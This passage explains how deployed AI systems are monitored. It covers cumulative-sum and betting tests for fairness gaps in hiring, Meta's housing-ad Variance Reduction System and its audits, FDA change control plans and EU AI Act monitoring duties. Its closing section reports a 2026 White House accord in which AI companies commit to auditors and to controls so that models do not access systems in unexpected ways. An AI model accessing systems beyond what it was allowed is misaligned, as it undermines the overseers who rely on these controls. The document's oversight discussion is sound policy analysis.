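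S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the gap in week t, group A's selection rate minus group B's, and k is an allowance for gaps too small to worry about. The sum S starts at zero, and the chain raises an alarm when S goes above a limit h. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative over a long run of good weeks and hiding a later problem.

With k = 0.03 and h = 0.10, a steady gap of 0.06 adds 0.03 a week to the sum, which passes h in week four and raises an alarm. A steady gap of 0.04 takes 11 weeks to raise an alarm, and one of 0.03 or less never does. To catch a bias against group A as well, the chain would run a second sum with the sign of x reversed.

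In practice, the measured gap varies from week to week, so the limit has to suit the number of applicants. With a fair tool and 100 applicants from each group a week, these settings would produce a false alarm about every 16 weeks. With 400 from each group, false alarms would be more than ten years apart. The smaller chain could raise h to 0.36 to put its false alarms about ten years apart, but it would then take about 12 weeks to detect a true gap of 6 points. Separate weekly tests strict enough to give equally few false alarms would take about a year to detect the same gap.

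Narla monitored corrected models with a cumulative sum, which adds up the amount by which a gap exceeds an allowance of 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit of 0.10. If a correction cuts a gap from 0.30 to 0.05, and the gap then returns to 0.20 in ten equal steps, the sum stays at zero until the fifth step, when the gap reaches 0.125. The alarm comes at the eighth step, when the gap is 0.17. In Narla's experiment, the monitor could distinguish models that had never met the target gap of 0.1 from those that met it and later slipped. However, Narla simulated the slippage and fixed its size in advance, so the experiment checks that the method works as designed but doesn't show how often real systems slip or how quickly a monitor would detect it.

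Not all commercial monitoring tools add up evidence this way. Narla describes Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and judges every period separately. Two widely used free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time.

### Testing by betting

A cumulative sum will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg et al., 2023) uses a method that limits the chance of ever raising one, however long the audit runs and however often the auditor checks the results.

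The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of €1 and bets that the tool favours group A. She takes applicants in pairs, one from each group. If the tool selects only the applicant from group A, she multiplies her stake by 1.4. If it selects only the applicant from group B, she multiplies her stake by 0.6. If it selects both or neither, her stake stays the same. If the groups have equal selection rates, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the stake can't grow on average. She may change the size of her bet before each pair, based only on earlier pairs. She raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches €20.

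An auditor who checks a fair tool with a stake of €1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20 by luck, however many pairs she examines. Suppose 1,000 auditors each do this and stop if they reach €20. They start with €1,000 between them, and because no bet is favourable, their total never exceeds that on average. No stake can fall below zero, so if more than 50 auditors reached €20 on average, their stakes alone would bring the average total above €1,000. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

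If the tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the auditor wins in 35% of pairs and loses in 15%. Her stake grows by about 4% per pair and reaches €20 after roughly 75 pairs on average. With rates of 50% and 45%, she would need about 1,200 pairs, even if she chose the best bet size from the start. In practice she has to learn that size as she goes, which takes longer.

Chain managers probably don't want an alarm about a tiny but real gap, which this test will eventually find. The auditor can avoid this by betting that the gap exceeds a tolerated amount, such as 0.03. A bias that appears after a long fair period is harder to handle. If she kept making the bets above against a fair tool, her stake would typically shrink to about one cent after 100 pairs, and she would have to win back her losses before she could detect a new bias. She can make smaller bets while she has no evidence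 of bias, or set aside part of the stake for later. The cumulative sum avoids this problem because it never goes below zero, but it lacks the betting method's lifetime limit on false alarms.

### An estimate after every decision

The chain may also want to know how large the gap is, even if it hasn't passed a limit. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe runtime monitors, programs that watch a system's decisions and update an estimated range for its unfairness after each one. The monitors don't need access to the model. In tests on simulated bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

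The researchers offer two kinds of guarantee. With a pointwise guarantee, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment chosen in advance. Someone who looks every day will sooner or later see a wrong range, for the same reason that the weekly tests gave false alarms. With a uniform guarantee, there is at least a 95% chance that every range the monitor ever gives contains the true value.

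Uniform ranges, which hold at all times, let the chain look whenever it likes, but they are wider than ordinary ones. If the tool has selected 500 of 1,000 applicants, an ordinary 95% range for its selection rate is 50% plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. A standard formula for a uniform range gives plus or minus about 4.8 points, even when tuned to work best at 1,000 applicants, so the range is about one and a half times as wide.

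These monitors assume that the decision process follows fixed probabilities, which is what "static" means in the paper's title. If the monitor can see only part of the process, they also assume that the process has run long enough to stabilize. A running estimate can hide a recent change. If the tool shows no gap over 10,000 applicants and then a 10-point gap over the next 1,000, the gap over the whole period is only 0.9 points. A chain worried about updates would do better to run a cumulative sum as well, or to restart the estimate with each new version.

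### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All of these methods work well for selection rates, because the chain knows immediately whom the tool selected. To monitor error rates, the chain also needs to know who would have done well, and better statistical methods can't provide that information.

A cashier's rating arrives after a year, so by the time the chain finds that good candidates from group B were getting low scores, the tool has been making the same mistake for another year. Early results can also mislead. Three months after a lender makes one-year loans, the only loans with a final outcome are those that defaulted. The lender can avoid this problem by comparing groups on loans of the same age, for instance by the share in default after three months. The chain could similarly ask for ratings after one month, but a one-month rating is a different label, and people who settle in slowly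 may look worse on it than they would after a year.

The chain never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose it hires everyone with a high score. Of the 400 applicants in group B, it would learn that 72 of the 120 high scorers did well, but nothing about how the 280 low scorers would have done. If none of those 280 would have done well, the tool's false negative rate is 0%. If all of them would have, the rate is 80% (280 of 352). The true rate in the example is 44%, but the chain could not tell from its records which value in this range is correct, however many weeks of records it collected.

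The only direct remedy is to select some people whom the tool would reject. If the chain hired 50 low scorers from group B at random and 10 did well, it could estimate that between 11% and 33% of all low scorers in that group would do well. The false negative rate would then be between 30% and 56%. But the chain would have hired 40 people who did badly. A lender would lose money on such an experiment, and a welfare office that investigated people at random would investigate more honest claimants.

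### What monitors lack in practice

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring. More than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the participants' comments and 87 papers. It reports agreement that monitoring is needed, but few established methods and no common vocabulary.

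Monitoring can be divided into six kinds: whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what effects it has on a large scale. An organisation can do one of these well and neglect the rest. For example, many companies that run software already watch for outages, but a tool can make unfair selections for years without an outage.

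Several of the problems that Rao and colleagues list would break the loop at a particular step. Logging is hard when a system runs across many servers, and companies share little information about data, model components or incidents. Drift is hard to detect, and so are the effects of people and AI systems reacting to each other. The experts also hadn't settled who should monitor systems or how often, though Article 72 of the EU's AI Act assigns monitoring to the provider. These findings are expert opinions, mainly about generative AI, and don't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well.

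### Meta's housing ads

The best public record of a fairness monitor in use comes from a US government lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook. In June 2022 the government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act in how it targeted and delivered housing ads. Meta denied it and settled the same month, paying a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the act. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which monitors who sees each housing ad and corrects imbalances in the audience while the ad is running.

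A landlord's ad can reach a skewed audience even if the landlord wanted everyone to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) that Meta holds an auction each time it has a space to fill. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, plus a score for the ad's quality. If Meta's model predicts that women are less likely to click on an ad for a flat, the ad will win fewer auctions to be shown to women.

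The VRS contains a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, described in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), the system waits until enough people have seen an ad, compares them with the audience the advertiser chose, and keeps measuring throughout the campaign. A learned model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. The model doesn't receive the viewer's sex or ethnicity, but it receives a list of numbers summarising the viewer. Those numbers must carry some information about the viewer's group, or the adjustments could not change the balance of groups among the people who see the ad.

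Meta reported every four months on how many housing ads had stayed within agreed limits. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the reports for the Justice Department. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the department consented to the choice.

#### The measure

Meta first works out the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads she saw, since someone who is online all day has more chances to see this one. It then compares each group's share of that total with the group's share of the times the ad was actually displayed, known as impressions. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

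variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move that share of impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. This measure is the total variation distance used earlier to compare tested applicants with actual ones, not variance in the usual statistical sense.

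The measure protects small groups poorly. If Black users make up 4% of an ad's eligible audience and none of them sees it, the variance can be as low as 4%, which is within the stricter of the settlement's two limits. A disparate impact ratio would be zero in the same case. The baseline also depends on the advertiser's choices. If a landlord advertises only in an area where few Black people live, the VRS uses that area's population as its target. The settlement separately restricted the targeting options that advertisers could use.

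#### The compliance figures

The targets are for coverage, the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 10%, or at most 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table gives the results for ads with at least 300 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its March and October 2024 reports of the same title. Each cell shows the result, followed by the target in brackets.

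| Variance | January–April 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 87.6% (80.6%) | 93.8% (90.2%) | 93.7% (90.2%) |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.1% (68.5%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 86.3% (78.3%) |
| Estimated ethnicity, up to 10% | 75.6% (69.7%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 83.8% (80.1%) |
| Estimated ethnicity, up to 5% | 52.1% (48.5%) | 58.8% (56.8%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

Meta met every target, though in late 2023 it met one ethnicity target by only 1.2 percentage points. Coverage for ethnicity rose throughout. The last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because in 2023 Meta counted only ads that started and finished within the period. It planned to count every ad that finished within the period from 2024. In the last column, about one ad in six still had a variance above 10% for ethnicity, which the settlement allowed.

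If Meta had missed a target, it would at first only have had to explain the likely cause and what it was doing about it. The parties could start the dispute procedure only after two misses in a row, and that procedure allowed at least 60 days of talks before either went to the judge. A failure that began on the first day of a reporting period could have lasted ten months before a court considered it, and many ads would have finished running by then.

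#### Estimating ethnicity

Facebook users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their ethnicity. The VRS estimates ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their postcode. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain postcode. Someone with that surname in that postcode then has a 75% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a person to an ethnic group if the chance that they belong to it is above 50%, and otherwise counts their ethnicity as unknown and leaves them out.

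Meta then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's ethnicity from them. It also leaves out people with unknown postcodes, postcodes with very few residents, and any day when an ad's audience had fewer than ten people. Guidehouse judged these omissions too small to affect the result.

The government's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status. The VRS measures none of these, so even perfect results for sex and ethnicity would not address those allegations.

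#### Checking a monitor with invented people

Guidehouse had no access to records of individual users. It recalculated the variances and the coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its results matched Meta's exactly in all three reports in the table. That rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic, but any errors in the totals would affect both calculations in the same way.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people. It drew their surnames and postcodes from the 2010 US census, assigned each a sex at random and made up how many times each had seen various fictional ads. Meta then ran this data through its system 30 times, with fresh noise each time, and Guidehouse did the same calculation once without noise. Guidehouse also tried a stricter rule that assigned a person to an ethnic group only if the chance of belonging to it was above 60%.

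| Calculation | Average variance | Ads up to 5% | Ads up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, no noise (Guidehouse) | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% threshold, with noise (Meta) | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% threshold, no noise (Guidehouse) | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

The noise generally made Meta look worse. If an ad's audience matches its target perfectly, noise can only increase the measured difference between them. The effect on a single ad could be large. One invented ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across runs. Coverage was especially sensitive to noise because nearly a third of the invented ads were within one percentage point of the 5% limit.

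The threshold for ethnicity mattered even more. Guidehouse accepted 50% because the research literature and the finance industry use values between 50% and 60%. But moving from one end of that range to the other cut the invented ads' coverage at the 10% limit from 96.0% to 59.5%. Those ads had random audiences, so the threshold might affect real ads much less. Still, Meta passed its real targets for ethnicity by one to eight points, so its compliance may depend on the threshold, and another competent analyst could have chosen a different one.

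The exercise also uncovered a fault in the monitor. Meta measures a sample of each ad's eligible audience, normally 6,000 people. While looking into the results from the invented data, Meta found that many samples were too small. In late November and December 2023, about 10% contained fewer than three-quarters of the people requested. The sampling system was designed to raise an alert at 1%.

Guidehouse concluded that the fault didn't affect compliance, partly because more than 99.7% of the samples still had at least 385 people. An estimate of a group's share from a sample of 385 can be off by about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the stricter limit on variance. (For a sample of 6,000, the error is about 1.3 points.) Guidehouse therefore estimated how much samples below 385 could have inflated the coverage, and found that Meta had passed by a wider margin than that. By the summer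 of 2024, at least 99.9% of samples had at least three-quarters of the people requested.

#### An evaluation from outside

Imana and colleagues also lacked privileged access, but they could buy ads. They first examined the settlement's terms and found three ways to meet its targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads.

The settlement counts impressions, and one person can account for many of them. If 500 men see an ad once and 50 women see it ten times each, the variance is zero. The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it has. Suppose 92 ads have 2,000 impressions each and 8 have a million each. If only the 92 smaller ads are balanced, coverage is 92%, enough to meet the highest target for sex, although about 98% of the impressions belong to unbalanced ads. Finally, Meta could achieve balance by showing an ad to fewer people. If 600 men and 400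 women would have seen it, cutting the number of men to 400 brings the variance to zero without showing the ad to any more women. The terms leave these possibilities open, but that doesn't show that Meta took advantage of them.

The researchers then ran pairs of identical real ads, one with the VRS and one without. The VRS reduced variance, which is independent evidence that the fast loop works. But advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Advertisers couldn't have discovered this themselves because Meta doesn't disclose how the VRS changes their bids, and Guidehouse couldn't have because it received no information about costs.

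An alternative that Imana and colleagues call budget-splitting reached more people in every group than the VRS did, and at a lower cost, so the extra expense appears to come from Meta's design and not from balancing an audience as such. Imana and colleagues recommend that official reviewers buy test ads as well. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, would go further by having platforms ask users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platforms' own predictions of relevance.

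#### After the court's oversight

Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023, although the settlement covered only housing. The published reports cover only housing ads, so they don't show whether the system worked as well for job and credit ads.

When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department announced that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. Public updates stopped well before then. The Justice Department's web page about the case lists five reports, the last published in October 2024 and revised that December. In January 2026, the latest date on the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) was still 24 January 2025. On the earlier schedule, three more reports would have appeared by then. In a December 2023 update on its own page,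 Meta promised to post reports there as they came out, but in July 2026 that update was still the latest one.

If the agreement ran its full term, Meta's duties to operate the VRS, meet the targets and pay a reviewer ended in June 2026. So did the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations, though the government can't revive the claims it gave up in the settlement. Meta's page doesn't show whether the VRS is still running. Outsiders can still buy pairs of test ads, as Imana and colleagues did, but they can't calculate coverage across all housing ads without Meta's totals.

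## How medical-device law and the EU AI Act combine approval with later checks

Meta monitored its housing ads because of a settlement that covered one company for a fixed term, but a general law can cover everyone who sells a certain kind of system. US medical-device law and the European Union's AI Act both combine an assessment before release with checks afterwards. They differ in who makes the assessment and in which changes a company may make without a new assessment.

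### The update problem

A US company generally needs the FDA's authorisation before it sells software that diagnoses or treats disease. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which screens patients for an eye disease caused by diabetes. IDx-DR was "locked", meaning that its model did not change with use and always gave the same result for the same input. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) reports that every learned model the agency had authorised by then was also locked.

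With a locked model, the FDA knows exactly what doctors will use. But the model can't learn from new patients, and if the company retrains it, the new version will probably need another review. Gerke and colleagues expect many companies to avoid updates because a review takes time and money, and requesting one draws attention to a weakness in the product already on sale. If the agency refuses or takes a long time, the company is left selling a product it has just admitted could be better.

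An adaptive model keeps learning in use, without waiting for another review, but next month's model may not behave like the one the agency reviewed. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call the regulator's choice between a locked regime and an adaptive one the "update problem".

In April 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise in which a company would describe its future changes in advance and the agency would approve them along with the product. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus less on plans for future changes and more on continuous monitoring. This monitoring would check whether a model stays reliable on new data, and would look for covariate shift, concept shift and instability, which is when nearly identical patients get different results.

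Their argument also applies to locked models, because the first Epic sepsis model performed differently across hospitals with the same weights.

### Judging the whole system of use

Gerke and colleagues go further and argue that regulators should judge the model together with the people and organisations that use it. Their main evidence comes from computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In the early 2000s the US government's health insurance programmes gave doctors a financial incentive to use it. A later study found that doctors detected cancer no better with the software, and in some ways did worse, because of how they worked with it.

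That is good evidence that testing the software alone can mislead. A trial in which doctors used the software in their ordinary work would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

A model's effect depends partly on factors outside the hospital. For example, a regulator might authorise a model assuming that a doctor can always overrule it, but if insurers pay only for the treatments it recommends, doctors will rarely do so. A more autonomous system may therefore be easier to assess, since its results depend less on how people react to it.

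In its fullest form, this approach would have the FDA authorise a model for one hospital at a time, after looking at staffing, training, insurers' rules and local liability law. Britain has a similar system for two techniques that prevent mothers from passing on mitochondrial disease, where a clinic needs a licence to use the technique and a further approval for each patient. Gerke and colleagues accept that regulating medical software this way is not feasible. The FDA lacks the staff and expertise, it traditionally does not regulate how doctors practise, and so much control could hold back innovation.

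They suggest smaller steps instead. The FDA required the maker of IDx-DR to train users. It could also require trials in the settings where hospitals will use a model, periodic retraining of staff, and statistics on how doctors' decisions change over time.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA kept its idea of approving changes in advance, and Congress gave it a legal basis in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the product. If the agency authorises both, the company can later make the planned changes without applying again.

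The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. One of its examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The agency leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of unstable episodes and the retrained model's rate may be at most 3 percentage points lower.

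| Part of the plan | What the company might write for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on more patients to reduce false alarms; all hospitals get the same version |
| Protocol: data | Where new recordings come from, who labels them, and how test patients stay separate from training patients |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what prompts a retraining |
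| Protocol: evaluation | Significantly fewer false alarms, with at least 87% of episodes caught |
| Protocol: updating | How hospitals learn of the change, how the company monitors the new version, and when it goes back to the old one |
| Impact assessment | The benefit of fewer interruptions, the risk of missed patients, and how the tests address that risk |

A year later the company retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 unstable episodes from new patients. The new version catches 895 of them, or 89.5%, and gives 300 false alarms, down from the original's 400. The 95% range for the share caught is 87.6% to 91.4%, all of it above 87%, so the update passes. The company installs it, revises the product's labelling, tells the hospitals and files the results.

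If the company had tested only 200 episodes and caught 179, the share would again be 89.5%, but the range would run from 85.3% to 93.7%. The company could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points, so the update would fail.

In the FDA's example, the company compares each new version with the original, not with the version before it. If each version were instead allowed to be 3 points worse than the last, the alarm could fall from 90% to 75% over five updates that all passed.

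Suppose instead that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the company wants to advertise this. The company needs a new application, because its plan had no method for testing predictions. Gerke and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this example, in which the alarm sounds 15 minutes ahead. They point out that the early warning might make the alarm less useful, because nurses who check a patient and find nothing wrong yet may start to ignore the alarm. A test on recordings would miss this because it involves no nurses.

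A company also needs a new application if it makes a change that its plan covers but doesn't follow the method in the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software can't get the kind of correct answers its protocol specified, so it tests the model against a different kind. Epic changed its definition of sepsis for its second sepsis model, which would probably have needed a new application for the same reason if it had been under such a plan.

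The FDA recommends that a company's plan contain a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes must keep the product within its intended use. A plan may let software install updates automatically, though the agency suggests limiting what those updates can do. It may also let the model develop differently at each hospital, but the company has to explain which local conditions justify a difference. If a company departs from its plan, the product is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

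The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current final guidance. It keeps the three parts and covers the three main routes to market: full approval, clearance of a product as substantially equivalent to an existing one, and classification of a new type of product. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, so a company can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

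The plan solves part of the update problem, since a company can improve its model without a new review and the agency still decides what counts as an improvement. It does less to address the concern that Babic and colleagues raised, because it covers changes the company makes on purpose, and a model can also become less accurate when its patients change. The 2024 text includes questions about how the company will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. But it calls for monitoring in use only "as applicable", and companies are free not to submit a plan.

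### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

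Suppose the maker of the cashier tool first sells it in the EU in January 2028. Before then, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets what the Act requires on matters such as data, accuracy, logging and human oversight. The maker writes the technical file that Annex IV requires, sets up a quality management system, checks the tool against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the tool complies.

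The company certifies its own cashier tool, and no outside assessor has to approve it. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. Medical software is more likely to have one because it follows the assessment procedure in the EU's device law, which often involves a notified body. If the company behind the cashier tool breaks its duties, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but only after an authority investigates.

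The company may also try the tool on real applicants before release, under a testing plan. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model showed how useful such a trial can be.

#### Substantial modification

Once the tool is on sale, the company needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the company did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the company specified in advance in its technical file don't count as substantial modifications.

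| Change to the cashier tool | In the original file? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on new ratings, with limits on how far selection rates may move | Yes | No |
| A new layout for the results page | No | No, as long as it doesn't affect compliance |
| Sales per hour as the label, in place of supervisors' ratings | No | Probably, because it changes whom the tool favours |
| Ranking current staff for promotion | No | Yes, because this is a new purpose |

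The exemption for planned changes resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA must authorise the plan first. The maker of a hiring tool sets and assesses its own limits for changes. It could allow selection rates to move by 20 percentage points, and outsiders might not notice until an authority asked for the file.

The shops can take on these duties too. A chain counts as the provider under the law if it substantially modifies the tool or uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider then normally has to hand over documents, disclose known faults and give the chain technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and the chain would then have to write a technical file about a model it can't examine.

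#### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it, and to check that it still meets the requirements. The provider must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical file.

The original Act told the European Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring tools. The European Union wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations, which is reasonable for products as different as a hiring tool and an X-ray reader. But two makers of hiring tools can then monitor different measures at different intervals, so a buyer may be unable to compare their results. For example, a maker whose tool is calibrated but has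 unequal selection rates has an obvious reason to prefer monitoring calibration.

The provider also depends on its customers, the deployers, for data about applicants. Article 72 lets the provider use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant.

#### Incident reports under Article 73

A provider has to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For hiring tools, the relevant incidents are breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination.

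The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread breaches. The provider must then investigate. It may not alter the system without first telling the authorities if the change could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

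It is much harder to tell whether a selection rate amounts to a breach than whether someone has died. Suppose the chain finds that the tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A court might call this discrimination, or might accept that the employer had a good reason for using the test. The provider therefore has to make a legal judgement before it knows whether it has anything to report. Reporting unfairness under Article 73 also depends on the monitoring under Article 72, because if nobody calculates the rates, nobody learns of an incident and the 15-day reporting period never starts.

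The amendments changed who receives some of these reports. If one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and the high-risk system built on it, the company usually reports to the Commission's AI Office, which also supervises the system. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to provide access to a system and appoint independent auditors.

#### Sensitive data under Article 4a

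Calculating selection rates by ethnicity requires recording applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids. The same restriction covers religion, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

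The cashier chain could therefore ask applicants about their ethnicity and calculate the rates itself, but only if other data, such as anonymous or artificial records, would not be enough. It would have to keep the ethnicity data secure, restrict who sees them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The chain is also not allowed to share the data with other parties. Read literally, this rule would prevent it from giving an outside auditor each applicant's ethnicity, although it could still supply totals for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. The deletion rule could also prevent later checks. If the chain corrects a bias in March and deletes the data, it can't use them to check error rates when the cashiers' ratings arrive the following January.

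Article 4a allows deployers to collect data on ethnicity but does not require it, so a chain that does not want to know its selection rates by ethnicity can leave the question off the form.

### Systems already on the market

The example assumed that the company first sold its tool in January 2028. If it had done so in November 2027, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems might not apply to the tool. They apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date.

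The 2026 amendments clarify that this grace period covers a type and model, so once the company has lawfully sold one copy before the date, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment. The exemption has no general end date, so a chain could buy the unchanged tool in 2035. The exemption also removes the duties to monitor the tool and report incidents, because these belong to the same Act, but laws against discrimination still apply.

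Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A welfare model like Amsterdam's would be covered by then, while a private employer's hiring tool might never be covered.

The grace period spares companies from redoing old products, but it recreates the update problem. A company that finds a bias in its tool can leave the design unchanged and stay exempt, or correct the bias and risk taking on every duty in the Act. A small correction may not count as a significant change, since the original Act's preamble gives that term much the same meaning as substantial modification. A new label or set of inputs would probably count as one, and the health tool needed a new label to correct its bias.

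### Where the burden should fall

Supporters of approval before release argue that if evidence comes only from use, the company learns of a harm only after patients or applicants have suffered it. Opponents reply that delaying a useful system also harms people, and that these people are harder to count because nobody records what the system would have done for them.

Whether to review an update before releasing it depends partly on how quickly monitoring can detect a fault. Suppose an update to the intensive-care alarm would prevent two injuries a month if it works, and would cause ten a month if it is faulty. A review takes six months and always finds the fault, while monitoring finds it after two months. Delaying a good update for review would allow 12 injuries it could have prevented, and releasing a faulty one would cause 20 before monitoring found the fault. Releasing first therefore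 does less harm on average if the chance of a fault is below 37.5% (12/32).

If monitoring takes a year to find the fault, a bad update causes 120 injuries, and releasing first is better only if the chance of a fault is below about 9% (12/132). The case for relying on later checks is therefore strongest when results arrive quickly and the company can reverse the change. It is weak for errors that show up only in a cashier's rating a year later, and weaker still for errors about rejected applicants, which may never show up. The calculation favors reviews by assuming they catch every fault. It also treats all injuries alike, although people may reasonably object more to an injury that a company caused than to one it failed to prevent.

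Both laws combine approval with later checks, but they divide the burden differently. Under the FDA's plan, a single review considers future updates in advance. Hiring tools need little approval under the AI Act, since companies assess themselves. Supporters of approval could fairly object that this gives up the main advantage of an advance check, which is that someone other than the seller looks at the evidence.

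Critics also say that approval favours large firms, because much of its cost is the same however many copies a company sells. A €50,000 assessment would cost a company with ten customers €5,000 per customer, and a company with a thousand customers €50 per customer. The European Union accepts part of this criticism, and said in the amendments that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months, extended the simplified technical file to some slightly larger companies, and let more small companies use a simpler quality management system.

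But monitoring favours large firms too. A provider whose only customer gets 40 applicants from group B a month would need almost ten months to collect the 385 cases in the earlier audit example, while one with 50 such customers could do it in about a week. Simpler forms don't shorten that wait. Small providers could pool their counts if their tools were the same, but the tools usually differ.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

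The largest US developers of general-purpose AI have a lighter arrangement. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. The White House said each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

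By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will introduce internal controls that should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the government's task force had already told AI companies in October to report incidents.

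Little is known about what the auditors will do. The quoted sentence could mean that they will monitor the models continuously, or that only the internal team will. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the two commitments separately and assigns monitoring only to the internal team. The reported terms set no standard for the auditors to apply, and don't establish whether they will see the models' weights or publish their findings. The terms mention only one specific risk, unexpected access to computer systems, and don't mention fairness.

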